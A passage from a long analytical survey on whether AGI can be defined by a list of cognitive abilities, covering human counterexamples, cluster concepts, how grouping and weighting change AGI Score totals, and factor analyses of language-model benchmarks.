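Lasting learning is the only item on all six lists. Language is on five, and so are speed and metacognition in one form or another. Only Newell's list has consciousness as a criterion.

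The workshop's list is the longest and omits only speed. Laird and Wray's omits the most, partly because it is a list of design features. They could reasonably leave out language if an agent with the features they list could learn one. Some lists also cover abilities that they don't list separately. *A Definition of AGI* has no social ability among its ten, but it includes empathy under common sense, recognising facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning.

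A list may omit an ability deliberately or by oversight. "A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that its conception of intelligence is not exhaustive, and gives bodily movement as an example of a deliberate omission. Movement is one of the eight intelligences in the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory, which Adams and colleagues summarise. Another is "naturalist" intelligence, roughly a talent for recognising plants and animals. None of the six lists has a separate entry for it, and this omission does not seem to have been deliberate.

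Agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors influenced one another. Laird built Soar with Newell, the workshop started from Laird and Wray's requirements, and Shane Legg co-wrote both a section of Voss's essay and Google DeepMind's taxonomy. Starting from the same theory doesn't guarantee the same list. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on CHC theory, as "A Definition of AGI" does, but keeps five domains, one of which combines vision, smell, touch and movement. It adds that psychologists keep reorganising CHC theory, so a list that covered the whole theory today might have gaps in ten years.

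### What designers have built

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, used a much larger sample. They found 195 cognitive architectures in surveys, online catalogues and Google Scholar, and kept 84, mostly ones with a working implementation, at least one practical application and several published papers. They then searched for all the projects that had used these 84 and found more than 900.

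Kotseruba and Tsotsos only accepted architectures with mechanisms for perception, attention, choosing actions, memory and learning. Counting how many architectures in their sample have each ability therefore can't show that these five are the core of intelligence.

About a third of the architectures support metacognition, and very few support theory of mind. Quantitative skills were so rare that the survey left them out of its analysis. Even perception is often limited, since almost half of the architectures have no vision.

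An ability may be rare because intelligence doesn't need it, because it is hard to build, or because nobody has funded the work. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It makes the first look doubtful for metacognition, because researchers wanted to use metacognition to find and correct bad decisions. But they had shown it to be useful only in narrow domains, such as puzzles with strings of letters.

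Kotseruba and Tsotsos say that no comprehensive list of the capabilities required for intelligence exists. They call their own selection restricted, but even so, they found no architecture that came close to covering it. For comparison, they mention that John Carroll, one of the psychologists behind CHC theory, catalogued nearly 3,000 cognitive abilities.

Whether a list of abilities is complete depends on whether each ability is necessary for general intelligence and, separately, on whether all of them together are sufficient.

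### Can a generally intelligent being lack an item?

People are agreed examples of general intelligence and no machine is, so the obvious place to look for counterexamples to a list is among people who lack one of its abilities.

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., lost almost all ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, when he was 27. He could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests. Over three days, he also got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. Burnell and colleagues note more generally that people can lose the ability to learn facts but keep the ability to learn skills.

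Molaison would have earned few of the ten points that "A Definition of AGI" gives for long-term memory storage. He was badly impaired, as the paper's comparison with amnesia implies, and needed care for the rest of his life. But it would be odd to say he no longer had general intelligence, so the comparison shows that memory storage is important but not that it is necessary.

Molaison could draw on 27 years of ordinary learning, but three young people whom Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described in 1997 had far less. Each had suffered damage at birth or in childhood to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. None could reliably recall what had happened that day, yet all attended mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were average or slightly below.

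So a person can grow up intelligent with hardly any memory for events. These three did retain facts and words, though, and there is no known case of someone who retained nothing and still became generally intelligent. Whether a memory item is necessary therefore depends on how broad it is. "Remembers events" is not necessary for people, while "retains something of what it learns" may well be. Broad items are more likely to be necessary, but they also exclude fewer systems.

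Some people with global aphasia, who can barely speak or understand speech after a stroke, can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what someone else believes. Most of them had decades of language before the stroke, so their cases show that thinking can continue after language is lost, but not whether it could have developed without language.

As with Keller and Hawking, these cases can't be combined, so they don't show that anyone could manage with neither memory for events nor language.

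Animals are less useful as counterexamples. In experiments that Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998, western scrub-jays searched for worms if they had hidden them recently, but for peanuts if the worms would have rotted by then. The jays kept track of what they had hidden, where and how long ago, without language. Voss would say that such animals have some generality, since he thinks of it as a continuum from fixed responses, through the flexibility of a dog, to human learning. But in all six lists, AGI means being able to do the human range of tasks. A jay can't do most of these, so its lack of language doesn't show that an AGI could do without language.

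### Gold medals and clocks

AI systems combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people rarely do. Stanford HAI documented models that performed at gold-medal level in olympiad mathematics but couldn't reliably read a clock. Most children learn to read a clock years before they see anything like an olympiad problem.

This case shows that a machine can do outstanding mathematics without an ability that every human mathematician has. The two abilities go together in people because of how they grow up and go to school, but machines develop differently. A list drawn from human psychology may therefore include abilities that accompany intelligence in people but contribute nothing to it in machines.

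GPT-6 Astra's weakness at clock reading would show that this ability, or vision more generally, is unnecessary for AGI only if Astra were an AGI, and people disagree about whether it is. Someone who agrees with OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra has brought us to AGI can treat each of its weaknesses as evidence that the corresponding item on the list was never necessary, while someone who trusts the list can treat the same weakness as evidence that Astra is not an AGI. The test results can't settle this disagreement, because each side assumes what the other wants to test.

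In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson suggest getting round this problem by including a fact about people in a theory of intelligence only if somebody can complete the sentence "This is what all cognitive/intelligent systems should do, because ...". Applying this test means giving reasons instead of searching for counterexamples.

Judged this way, some items in the table are much easier to justify than others. A system needs lasting learning because the world changes and nobody can supply all the necessary knowledge in advance. It needs speed if it must respond to events before they pass, metacognition if it sometimes has to decide whether to ask for help, and movement only if it has physical work to do. Newell and his co-authors admitted that they could see no evident function for self-awareness, and nobody has since given a reason to include consciousness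 that convinces most of the field.

Most of these reasons apply only to a system that operates in a certain way and in a certain kind of environment. They don't show that every possible AGI needs the abilities on the list, but they support a narrower claim that people can check.

### Having every ability and failing anyway

Suppose an AI system works at a post office counter. It has passed separate tests of hearing, memory, deduction, theory of mind and planning. A regular customer, sounding upset, asks to send £2,000 to a nephew who phoned last night. A month ago she mentioned that she was an only child and had never married. A good clerk would remember this, work out that she is unlikely to have a nephew, realise that she believes she has spoken to one, and find a kind way to delay the payment.

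Every step is easy. The system might answer correctly if asked whether an only child who never married can have a nephew. But nobody at the counter asks, and if the system doesn't connect last month's conversation with today's request, it will send the money. It has every ability on the list but lacks something almost any clerk has.

The architectures in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey are a real example of the same gap. The survey's charts credit an architecture with every ability shown by any project built on it, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn that this doesn't mean a single system has them all. Most architectures need a separate model, a new set of parameters or a new knowledge base for each task. The survey names one exception, SPA, which could switch between eight unrelated tasks without any of these changes. An architecture could therefore have a tick in every column even if nobody had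 built an agent with more than two or three of the abilities.

The obvious remedy is to test abilities together. "A Definition of AGI" partly does this, because its tasks often need several abilities at once. To understand a film, for instance, a system has to combine vision, hearing and working memory. Burnell and colleagues added problem solving and social cognition for the same purpose, and they want testers to measure how well a system integrates every combination of its senses.

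Vision, hearing and text can be combined in four ways, counting combinations of two or more. Adding touch raises the number to 11, and ten abilities have 1,013 combinations. A tester can try a sample of these, as tests of the two composite faculties in effect do, and success on a good sample is decent evidence that a system can handle the rest. The list still isn't strictly sufficient, because a system might handle every combination in the sample and fail at another, such as the one needed at the post office.

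A list could instead include one more item, the ability to combine all the others whenever a situation calls for it. This would probably make the list sufficient. But an evaluator who could tell whether a system had that ability would hardly need the rest of the list, because the new item means nearly the same as "is generally intelligent", which the list was supposed to explain.

Agassi (2004), in *Newell's list*, offers another way to look for gaps. He argues that if Newell's criteria described cognition completely, the Newell Test would include the Turing test, and he denies that the criteria are complete. A system that met every item on a complete list should also pass any other sound test of intelligence without further work. This check is only as good as the other test, and the Turing test is a poor choice because a machine could fail it just for impersonating a human badly. A month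 of ordinary jobs chosen by people who did not write the list would be a better test.

### Why no list of skills could be long enough

Some researchers think AGI shouldn't be defined by a list at all, because any finite list will leave out skills that people could learn. A list written in 1950 would not have included editing video or flying a drone, but people alive then could have learned both. A developer could also build a system that has only the listed skills, such as a program with separate code for each one. These researchers therefore argue that the definition should require the ability to acquire skills instead.

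François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, made the best-known version of this case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He points out that developers can raise a system's skill at a given task as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. A test of skill would give them the same score, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

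Legg and Hutter get a similar openness from their "wide range of environments". In the mathematical version, which Adams and colleagues describe in outline, an agent's intelligence is its average success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence of the agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward in that environment

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit shortest program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit shortest program about one in a million. The sum has infinitely many terms, so no finite list of tasks could replace it and nobody can calculate it exactly. There is also no general method for finding K.

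Wang quotes a less formal statement from 2007, in which he and Goertzel defined AGI as a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". He also warns that people often say a system has a capability when they have seen only one instance of it. For example, someone may report that a model can plan after watching it plan a holiday. This warning applies to every list in this literature.

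The argument works well against lists of skills or tasks, such as chess, driving and making coffee, but less clearly against lists of abilities. Speakers of a language can form an unlimited number of sentences from a limited number of words and rules. Similarly, a few abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning might let a system acquire any number of skills. Voss himself held this view in 2002, when he proposed only five abilities. The objection still applies to tests, because a tester can only examine an ability through particular tasks. Using new and private tasks reduces this problem but can't remove it.

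### Learning as one more item

Defenders of lists can easily reply that learning can be one of the required abilities, as it already is on all six lists. A system that could not learn would then fail to qualify, however many of the other abilities it had.

One could object that this leaves the other items with little purpose. A new machine might see, hear, reason and remember as well as a person but know no facts, be unable to read and have never seen a number. It would lose 30 points of the AGI Score for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, so it could score at most 70%. If it learned as well as a child, it could earn those points in a few years. GPT-5 had 29 of those 30 points but none for memory storage, and no amount of ordinary use would have raised its memory storage score. Voss cares more about a system's ability to acquire knowledge than about how much it has, so he should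 prefer the new machine and see the 30 points as a measure of how much a system has been taught.

The rejoinder is right about knowledge, reading and mathematics, which are products of learning, but wrong about attention, working memory and probably some reasoning, which a system needs in order to learn. For example, someone who can't concentrate won't fix this by taking a course that requires concentration. So the defender can keep a shorter list of the abilities that learning depends on.

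Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson note that researchers study learning on the job, learning from one example, transferring knowledge between tasks and learning over a lifetime as separate topics. They believe these would come together as one whole in a system whose learning didn't follow a fixed algorithm, and that separating them makes AGI harder to build. Current methods don't behave like this. In the 2026 comparison of ways to keep a model up to date, prompts, distillation and reinforcement learning each had different strengths. The researchers could correctly reply that all of those methods are fixed algorithms, but their own claim would still be untested.

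Even the abilities on the list that come from learning are useful for finding faults. If a machine fails to learn bookkeeping, its separate results for reading, arithmetic and attention may show why. But a list used this way is only a working checklist.

Defining AGI by the ability to learn, instead of by a list, also has problems. Nobody can learn everything, so the definition has to specify a range. Adams and colleagues say that human intelligence is biased towards the kinds of environment in which people grow up, which nobody has managed to describe formally. An evaluator therefore has to pick some things for the system to learn, and any test will have gaps even if the definition has none. The condition "given proper experience" also makes failure hard to establish, because a defender can always say that the experience wasn't proper.

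### Enough items, none of them essential

The cases of Molaison and of people with aphasia suggest a different kind of definition, which might require most of the abilities on the list but no particular one.

Ludwig Wittgenstein described concepts of this sort in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using games as his example. Chess, patience, football and a child throwing a ball at a wall are all games, but he could find nothing common to all of them. Some have winners, some need skill and some are just amusing. He compared their overlapping similarities to those in a family, where two sisters may have the same nose and two cousins may have the same way of walking, but there is no feature that everyone shares.

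Berys Gaut gave the idea a more exact form in 2000 by treating art as what philosophers call a cluster concept. He listed ten properties, including beauty, originality, complexity and the expression of emotion. An object with all ten is art, and an object with none of them isn't. An object with only some of them may be art, and no single one is necessary.

A list of ten abilities becomes a definition of this kind if it requires an AGI to have at least eight of them. There are then 56 ways to qualify, and two systems that qualify may have only six of the listed abilities in common. Molaison, who lacked lasting memory for events, still qualifies, and so does a person with aphasia. No single ability is necessary, so there is no need to argue over whether a particular one is. Leaving an ability off the list also matters less, because a system that has nearly all the others will probably be classified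 correctly whether or not the list includes it.

Reynolds's comparison of intelligence with a biological species relies on a more demanding idea, the philosopher Richard Boyd's "homeostatic property cluster", in which causes in the world keep the properties together. For example, a tired person whose working memory is failing may rely more on old knowledge and so still reason fairly well. Reynolds objects that CHC theory describes which abilities go together in people but doesn't explain why. He distinguishes the causes that hold abilities together within one person, such as brain development and deliberate strategies, from those that do so across a population, such as schools.

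This gives him a further reason to deny that a list of abilities is sufficient. If a system had all of them today but nothing that maintained them under strain, he would say that it has a profile of capabilities without general intelligence. Requiring stability also makes his account stricter than Gaut's. He thinks membership is a matter of degree, but he treats both stability and the ability to retain something between sessions as constitutive, which makes two requirements that looked optional close to essential.

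Boyd's idea is hard to apply to machines at all. Biologists can study what holds a species together by examining many of its members, but there is no population of AGIs to examine. The causes that keep human abilities together may be absent in machines, as the models that couldn't read clocks suggest. If so, we can learn little from the human cluster about which abilities a machine needs.

Fourati's complaint that the AGI Score lets strengths hide a missing ability applies to the simpler version too, since a rule requiring eight of ten abilities allows two to be missing entirely. Few people will mind if those two are taste in music and quickness with a mouse, but hardly anyone would accept a system as AGI if it lacked lasting learning and reasoning. The list could make certain items compulsory, but those items would then be necessary conditions again, and all the earlier questions about necessity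 would apply to them.

For many purposes none of this matters. A cluster concept still classifies the clear cases, excluding a chess program and including a system that has all the abilities and can use them together. A researcher can also use the list to choose what to work on next without deciding exactly which systems count as AGI.

Whether a list can be complete matters a great deal to anyone who has to decide if a particular system is an AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted fixed criteria, but a cluster concept doesn't fix how many abilities are enough. Two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the system is an AGI, because one thinks eight abilities are enough and the other wants nine. Both would be using the concept correctly. If a contract or a law depended on the answer, its drafters would have to choose a number themselves, much as legislators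 set the age of adulthood at eighteen, a convention that works well enough.

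## Whether the items, groupings and weights can be non-arbitrary

Anyone who defines AGI by a list of abilities has to decide more than how many of them a system must have. The designers of the decathlon, a contest for all-round athletes, had the same problem. They chose which skills to include, such as javelin but not swimming. They also chose how finely to divide those skills, and settled on four races, three jumps and three throws. They needed scoring tables to weigh a long throw against a fast 400 metres. Officials who use the total to decide who qualifies for a championship must also set a minimum score.

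Like a decathlon, an AGI list requires four choices: the items, their grouping, their weights and the level that counts as enough. These choices affect one another. If decathlon officials counted the four races as a single event, running would carry less weight, and the best throwers would rank higher with the same performances. Here, a choice is arbitrary if nobody can give a reason to prefer it to an alternative that would change the result.

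*A Definition of AGI* requires full marks for every ability, which add up to 100% however anyone groups or weights the abilities. Whether a system is an AGI by that definition therefore depends only on the items and the level required for each. Grouping and weights affect the scores of systems that fall short, and people use those scores to judge progress.

### What can justify an item

The participants in the 2009 roadmap workshop relied mostly on intuition. Intuition is a good enough reason to look into an ability, but it can't settle a disagreement. If one researcher feels that an AGI needs a sense of smell and another doesn't, neither has any evidence to show the other.

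Laird and Wray instead derived requirements from a description of the agent's environment, and Bieger and Thórisson from the job of air traffic control. A derivation can show that an item is necessary for that environment or job. It can also show how well the agent must perform, which the other grounds can't. If a hospital robot can't see a bed until it is three metres away, it must be able to stop within three metres, however quickly people react. But a derivation helps little with grouping the items, since nothing about the hospital determines whether quick and slow decisions are one requirement or two.

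CHC theory, and therefore the AGI Score, is based mainly on statistics from human tests. These statistics can justify a grouping, because they show which abilities tend to be strong or weak together in the same person, but they can't show that an ability is necessary. For example, vocabulary and general knowledge could correlate just as strongly even if neither were useful.

Burnell and colleagues drew on experimental psychology for Google DeepMind's taxonomy. That field mostly studies how processes work inside a person. Cases such as Henry Molaison's show that remembering events and learning skills depend on partly separate mechanisms. That is a good reason to list them separately for people, though a machine may have other mechanisms. Burnell and colleagues also note that many debates about human cognition are unsettled.

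| Ground | Which items | How to group them | How to weigh them | What level is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Suggests candidates | Suggests headings | No help | No help |
| Derivation from an environment | Yes, for that environment | Little help | Possibly, by how often tasks need each item | Yes, for that environment |
| Human test statistics | No help | Yes, for differences between people | Possibly, by how well each item predicts the others | Only relative to other people |
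| Experimental psychology | Shows what people have | Yes, for mechanisms in people | No help | Only relative to other people |

None of these grounds supports all four choices, so authors have to make some of the choices on another basis. *A Definition of AGI* takes its items and groups mainly from CHC theory, but gives every ability a weight of 10% "to prioritize breadth".

### GPT-5's score under other groupings

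Equal weights sound neutral, but they are equal only for one particular grouping. Other groupings give GPT-5 a different total from its published 57%.

Someone could reasonably argue that knowledge, literacy and mathematics belong together because they all come from schooling. GPT-5 scored 9, 10 and 10 out of 10 on these, so replacing the three scores with their average, 9.67, would make its total 37.67 out of 80, or 47%. Someone else could merge working memory, storage and retrieval because all three are kinds of memory. GPT-5 scored 4, 0 and 4 on those, so using their average, 2.67, would make its total 51.67 out of 80, or 65%. An evaluator who left out speed, as Google DeepMind did, would get a total of 54 out of 90, or 60%.

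| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal abilities, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged | 19% | 47% |
| Three kinds of memory merged | 29% | 65% |
| Speed left out | 27% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of the ten | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean is zero because both models got zero for memory storage, the problem that Fourati had to work around.

The 18-point gap between 47% and 65% comes entirely from how the abilities are grouped, and neither grouping is unreasonable. Changing the weights has a similar effect. If an evaluator keeps the ten abilities but weights each anywhere from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total can range from 43.5% to 70.5%.

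GPT-5 can't store memories, and memory remains its weakest area in every version. Even with the three kinds of memory merged, it scores 2.67 out of 10, just below its 3 for speed. GPT-5 also scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead.

Comparisons are less secure when each of two systems is better at something, because the grouping of abilities can change which system scores higher. Suppose a system has GPT-5's scores, except that it gets full marks for memory storage and only 5 out of 10 each for knowledge, literacy and mathematics. With ten equally weighted abilities, it scores 53% and GPT-5 scores 57%. If the evaluator merges knowledge, literacy and mathematics into one ability, leaving eight with equal weights, it scores 54% and GPT-5 scores 47%.

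Forecasts have the same problem. A system that is perfect except that it has no memory storage scores 90% under the published scheme, 87.5% if the school subjects are merged and 96% if the kinds of memory are merged. The grouping alone could therefore determine whether a prediction of a score above 95% by a certain year is right.

Some weights come about without anyone choosing them. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average. On these two subjects alone, a model that gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right scores 84%, while a model with the opposite strengths scores 56%. There is no reason to think that law is the better sign of general intelligence,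 and Sühr and colleagues find it absurd that a developer could make a model more generally intelligent by training it on legal questions.

### What a factor is

Hendrycks and his colleagues could reply that they based their groups on CHC theory, which summarises more than a century of factor analysis. If factor analysis finds real divisions in intelligence, merging three kinds of memory would be a mistake and not just another convention.

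But a factor describes how the members of a sample differ from one another. Suppose we recorded the engine power, seat material and sound quality of a thousand cars. These would correlate, because expensive cars tend to have powerful engines, leather seats and good loudspeakers. Factor analysis would produce a factor we might call luxury. Luxury would help us predict a car's price, but it isn't a component of the car, and the engine doesn't need the seats to run.

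The same doubt applies to *g*, the general factor at the top of CHC theory. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from *g* as a single capacity that causes people to do well on many tests, which is only a theoretical possibility. One alternative Krakauer mentions is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, first published in 1916. Suppose the mind had 100 small, unrelated processes and every test drew on a random half of them. Any two tests would share about 25 of their 50 processes, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5, which is close to what psychologists find among human tests. An analyst would then find a strong general factor in the scores, even though no general ability produced them.

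Broad abilities could arise in a similar way. Vocabulary and general knowledge may form a factor only because people who read a lot pick up both.

The CHC groups are a good, non-arbitrary way to describe how people differ. They appear in many sets of tests, help predict how people do at school and work, and help clinicians identify learning disabilities. To use them for machines, one has to assume that the tests measure the same things in machines as they do in people, or that a machine's abilities correlate in the same way.

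### When the same test measures something else

Sühr and colleagues argue that a human test can give a number for a machine without measuring what it measures in people. In their example, if a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm read zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead.

Psychologists check for this with a condition called measurement invariance. A test meets it if people with the same amount of the underlying ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the score, ξ the ability, g the group and F the distribution of scores. In the simplest case, each score depends on ability like this:

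score = α + λ × ability + noise

Here α is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero, and λ, the loading, is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose a memory test has an α of 20 and a λ of 10 for people. For language models λ is also 10, but α is 50, because much of the material is still in their input while they answer. A person with an ability of 5 and a model with an ability of 2 would then both be expected to score 70. An evaluator who saw two scores of 70 would wrongly conclude that the model's memory was as good as the person's.

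Nobody can observe the ability directly, so researchers estimate α and λ separately for each group and compare them. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), both must match before researchers can treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability. If the factors found in people collapse when researchers analyse models, this is a strong warning that the test works differently for models, but it isn't a formal test of invariance.

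A low score on the same test can suggest poor memory in a person but trouble using a picture in a model. This happens with a test in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026). The player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. Good players avoid boxes they have already ruled out. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures, and GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also got the same information in words.

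Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, but only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse in the conditions that people found harder. The other eight showed no such pattern or the reverse.

Measurement invariance isn't always necessary. Someone who wants to know whether a system can transcribe speech in a noisy pub can just check the transcript. They need invariance when they treat the transcript as a sign of something broader, such as good hearing in general. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and his colleagues need it because they use the tests to find out whether AI systems have the underlying abilities that people have. An evaluator who can't establish invariance could use many more tasks, so that the conclusion depends less on which ability each task represents.

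### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers can also run factor analysis on AI systems, treating models as the test-takers. If they found the same factors as in people, the case for using the CHC groups would be much stronger.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues made the first such attempt in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Ryan Burnell later led Google DeepMind's taxonomy. Ilić and Gignac tested the CHC groups more directly in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, revised 2024). The 2026 studies include those by Krakauer and by Haznitrama and colleagues, and *CogBattery*, which compares models with people on tasks from psychology. Some use principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most.

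| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis with no structure fixed in advance | Three factors, which explain 82% of the variation in scores |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Test of four CHC abilities under a general factor, then of a simpler structure | The CHC structure failed; a general factor explains 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis with no structure fixed in advance | One factor, which explains 75% |
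| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | The first component explains 90% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Psychological tasks | Principal components and factor analysis | Two dimensions; the first component explains 39% |

Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The first two sound like human abilities, but CHC theory has no ability like the third. The statistical fit was poor, though a second method that works better with small samples gave much the same factors. The researchers also warned that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks included, and that naming the factors is partly subjective.

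Ilić and Gignac chose their 12 tests to represent four CHC abilities: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. When they fitted this structure to the scores, the estimated variances of two abilities were negative, which is impossible. A simpler structure fitted acceptably, with one general factor and a second factor that merged knowledge with reading and writing. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. If an evaluator followed this result and merged knowledge with reading and writing in the AGI Score, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 53%.

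After subtracting the general component, Krakauer found that competition mathematics grouped with PhD-level science questions, and school arithmetic with programming. This split mathematics, a single ability in CHC theory, between two groups. The groups were also unstable. After the subtraction, the correlation between competition mathematics and science was 0.92 among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 0.13 among seven models from the following months. The general component explained 92% of the variation in the earlier set of models, 80% in the next and 64% in the newest, though the newest set had just four models and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

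Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports one large general component, and a second, much smaller one of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks, in which they act over many steps, but bad at vision and mathematics. That combination isn't a recognised human ability. It may reflect one company's priorities in training, so the name "Claudiness" seems fair. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so the categories make some difference, but not much.

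### Do human-like abilities appear?

A general factor clearly appears, and it is usually stronger than in people. The broad human abilities mostly don't, at least so far.

A strong general factor means that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others. This could be just as true of a group of very weak models, so a strong general factor doesn't mean that the models are close to AGI. Psychologists have reported general factors in dogs and deer.

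The failure to find broad abilities is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models differ so much in size. In a group of people aged from four to forty, the older ones would do better on almost every test, and the difference between verbal and spatial ability would be hard to see. If model size accounted for three-quarters of the variation in every test score, and the rest was unrelated between tests, every pair of tests would correlate at 0.75, close to the average Ilić and Gignac found.

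Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the factors researchers extract are often proxies for model size. *CogBattery* reports a correlation of 0.80 between its first component and the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). But size can't be the whole explanation, because in Ilić and Gignac's data the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at only 0.54. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, but when Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the first component still explained 77% of the variation.

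*CogBattery* comes closest to a direct comparison with people. Sorting its main measures into five groups of abilities didn't reliably explain the models' scores better. But the researchers simulated scores with groupings as strong as those in people, and concluded that their test can't show that models lack such abilities. In 345 people who did five of the tasks, the expected groups were somewhat clearer than in the models, but the difference could have been due to chance.

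Narrow sets of tests are another problem, because a factor can't appear if nobody tested the ability behind it. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests involved pictures or remembering anything from one day to the next. The *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes the early studies' conflicting results to such gaps. It notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and that AI systems may need a different set, just as children and adults need different ones.

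It is also unclear which models belong in the sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website, many of them near-copies, and cut these to 591, partly by dropping models whose names were too similar. Psychologists can take a random sample of adults, but nobody knows what a random sample of language models would be. Sühr and colleagues point out that thousands of public models derive from a small number of originals.

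Whether a grouping can be tested also depends on how researchers set up the analysis. An exploratory analysis starts without fixed groups and always produces some factors. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calls these factors "a product of the analysis rather than a hypothesis the data can reject". Ilić and Gignac instead specified four CHC abilities beforehand, and the data rejected them.

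Groupings can still be better or worse, because researchers can test how well they predict scores. Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its abilities and its abilities affect its test scores, with measurement error. It predicted scores on new tests more accurately than an approach that ignored measurement error. A grouping that keeps predicting well on new tests and new AI models is arguably more than a convention.

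Anyone who has a model's weights can also look for divisions within that model by disabling some of its components and seeing which abilities fail together, much as neurologists learned from patients such as Molaison. Divisions found this way would be real for that model, but researchers would have to check them again for the next one, which might have a different design.

### Which people, and how good?

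Most of the lists set the required level by comparison with people. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind use adults who have finished upper secondary education. The choice of comparison group can change the verdict. Suppose all adults average 100 on some test, those with upper secondary education average 105, and both groups have a standard deviation of 15. A system that scores 103 is at about the 58th percentile of all adults but only the 45th of the more educated group. By the standard Google DeepMind suggests, it has a significant weakness compared with the more educated group but not compared with all adults.

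The date of the sample also matters. The psychologist James Flynn found that average scores on American intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. A machine that matched the median adult of 1950 might, with the same abilities, have been well below the median by 2000.

The format of the items also affects the results. Haznitrama and colleagues gave groups of nine people pattern puzzles written in letters and symbols, and they solved about 43% of them. Other researchers had reported 81% for people on a picture version. GPT-5 beat the human average on the written puzzles, solving 54% when it could choose from a list of answers. But models generally do worse with pictures, which people find easier. Using only one format would therefore mislead testers about how well a model reasons compared with people.

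There is no obviously correct percentile either. The median suits someone who wants to know whether a system can do what a typical person does, and the 99th percentile suits someone who wants to know whether it can match almost anyone. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter test, in which a system has to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of people tested, so a laboratory could make AGI harder to reach just by recruiting more volunteers. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 people will typically score about 138 and the best of 10,000 about 158.

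### Why compare machines with people at all?

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and his colleagues, gives the usual defence, that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. A definition that ignored them could not be checked against any real case.

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop testing AI with human tests and look for traits that differ between AI systems. Anxiety may not be a meaningful trait for a language model, and some traits that matter for models may not apply to people. This seems a good way to compare models, but it wouldn't by itself show whether a model is an AGI, since the term refers to the range of tasks that people can do.

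But the argument that people are the only example gives much more support to using them as a standard for what an AGI should accomplish than to the claim that its abilities should divide up like ours. A tester can ask whether a machine could do the work of a clerk, a nurse and a carpenter without assuming how many separate abilities it uses.

A mathematical definition of intelligence that makes no reference to people still needs a convention to set its weights, as the AGI Score does, though the convention is harder to notice. Legg and Hutter's formal measure gives more weight to environments with short programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of language can change how intelligent an agent is rated, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

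### Conventions with a purpose

A convention doesn't have to be arbitrary. No law of nature determines how much bread should count relative to petrol in a consumer price index. Statisticians weight each item by its share of a typical household's spending, because they want to measure how fast that household's costs are rising. An index for pensioners would need different weights, since pensioners spend a larger share of their money on heating. Both sets of weights have a reason behind them and can be checked against records of what people buy.

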